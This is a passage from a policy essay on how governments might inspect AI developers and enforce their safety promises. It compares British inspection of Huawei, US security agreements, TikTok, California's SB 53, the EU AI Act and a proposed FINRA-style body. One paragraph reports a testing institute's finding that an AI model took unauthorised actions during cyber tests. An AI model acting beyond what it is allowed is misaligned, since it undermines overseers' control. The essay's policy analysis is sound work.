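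For years the inspectors also struggled to show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Engineers convert readable source code into machine code before they ship a product, and the centre could not reliably reproduce Huawei's shipped version from the source it had received. An AI inspector could face the same difficulty, because a company might submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. As a partial remedy, the company could give the inspector a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use without holding the weights. But this would not reveal a model that the company had never declared.

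The board could criticise Huawei but not fine it. Huawei admitted inspectors because it wanted British customers, and Britain's real sanction was to stop its operators from buying Huawei equipment. Britain eventually did so, after American chip controls had changed the equipment so much that British experts could no longer vouch for it. Through inspection, the government learned when it could no longer rely on the company, which is much of what a rival state would want from inspecting an AI developer.

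Britain now does something similar with American AI models. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament on 3 December that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). In August the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. So a foreign government can publish embarrassing findings about an American company and remain welcome. But Britain is a close ally, and the institute depends on the companies' cooperation to test models before release.

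That goodwill proved limited within weeks. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He named no consequence if the company refused again.

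### Promises that a government can fine a company for breaking

The United States already signs enforceable security agreements with companies over foreign investment. When a foreign investor buys into an American business, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can clear the deal on condition that the companies sign such an agreement. The companies may have to keep sensitive data in the country, appoint a security officer whom the government approves, and admit outside auditors.

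Since December 2024 the maximum fine for a breach has been $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the company's interest in the American business, whichever is greatest. In 2024 the committee announced its largest penalty until then, $60 million against T-Mobile, whose main shareholder is Deutsche Telekom of Germany. T-Mobile had signed an agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint, but in 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failed to report some of the incidents promptly. Another company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, leaving the post of security director vacant. A published policy would not have allowed the government to impose these penalties.

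These agreements work because the government has access to the business and can seize its money. But the United States has refused to rely on one when it distrusted the company's home state. In 2022 TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, offered to let the American company Oracle store American users' data and inspect the app's source code, and to give the US government the power to shut the app down. Officials rejected the offer because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that they would detect a breach in time. They said Oracle would need three years to review the code, which ran to about two billion lines. Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

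TikTok offered a contract, an inspector and an off switch. China could reasonably ask an American AI company for at least as much, but nobody has offered China any of the three.

### Laws that bind companies to their published safety policies

California and the EU have gone some way toward making AI companies' own promises enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

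| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce systemic risks |
| What it must give officials | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from using its models internally | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
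| Who enforces | California's attorney general | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither enforcer appears to have announced a penalty against an AI developer under these rules by early December 2026, when the Commission had held its powers for only four months.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California, or about eleven minutes' revenue, and $1.5 billion in Europe, or about eleven days' revenue. If each breach had a 20% chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $200,000 in California and $300 million in Europe. A company that stood to gain $100 million from a breach would therefore have a financial reason to keep its word in Europe but not in California.

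SB 53 makes a company answerable for breaking its own framework, but the company chooses what the framework contains. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, interpreting its framework to require the safeguards only for models that also had another capability.

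A company can also keep its bolder promises out of the binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Nathan Calvin called the framework weaker and objected that it contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records Amodei's reply that the company needs the flexibility. Both may be right, because the threat of a fine makes a promise more believable but also makes a company more careful about what it promises.

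The law lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so California's officials may eventually see the redacted parts. Foreign governments cannot expect to see them, and only California's attorney general can seek the fines.

SB 53 may not survive as written. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a federal law that would override many of them. Congress does not appear to have passed one. In the autumn of 2026 a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic, which had shared it with Congress. It would have replaced significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out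 that the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky.

### A FINRA for artificial intelligence

Some people would go further and make the industry police itself under government supervision. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary accord signed at the White House will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, had set out a detailed version of this idea in April.

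Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that every American brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and is funded by their fees. FINRA writes their rules, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves major rules in advance and has 60 days to reverse minor ones. Members can appeal penalties to FINRA, then to the Commission, and finally to a federal court.

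Thomas would have Congress create a similar supervising agency for AI and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, now a voluntary body. If a member's new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological danger, for example, the member would have to run further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the member. If the Forum did nothing, the supervising agency could sue. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, the companies could agree on standards without breaking antitrust law, which is one of the main obstacles to the mutual promises that AI companies have discussed.

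The usual objection is that the industry would capture its regulator. Thomas concedes the risk but replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a role. Thomas also admits that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors and whistleblower protections. With so few members, each with a seat on the board, a company might treat a rival's breach leniently because it expected the same in return.

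FINRA's record is mixed as well. It failed to stop Bernie Madoff, who ran a vast fraud for decades. Thomas argues that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers more easily than a developer could among a dozen companies. That is probably true of released models, but it is less clear that the companies would notice if one of them secretly trained a model, since they cannot see into each other's data centres.

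Thomas also claims that no developer would be at a disadvantage for investing in safety, because all would face the same standard. This holds only for companies subject to American law. Chinese developers would not have to join, and American members could soon cite them as a reason to loosen the rules, as Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

Thomas's plan gives the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties, because the American constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. A rival state would also worry that the agency could approve a weaker rule or overturn a penalty if the US government wanted a dangerous model.

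### What a foreign state cannot demand

Under the FINRA proposal, evidence of a breach would go to an American agency, and American officials and judges would decide what to do about it. A foreign government could comment on a draft rule, like any member of the public, but it would have no right to inspect a company or to appeal if the agency decided not to punish one. SB 53 leaves foreign governments in the same position. METR answers to no government, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent.

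The EU comes closest to having its own power to inspect a company and punish a breach. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer and order the model off the European market. American companies accept this because they want European customers. But the Commission's powers concern models that companies put on that market, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company could largely escape European control by keeping its most dangerous model in house or supplying it only to the American military.

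A state where the company does not sell can do even less. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors can enter private plants, and members can hold a government responsible if a plant refuses them. AI has no equivalent treaty. If an American company secretly broke a promise to hold back a model, China could not send inspectors, read the evidence that METR had to redact, or sue under California law. It could ask the US government to intervene, but the US has signed no agreement that would require it to.
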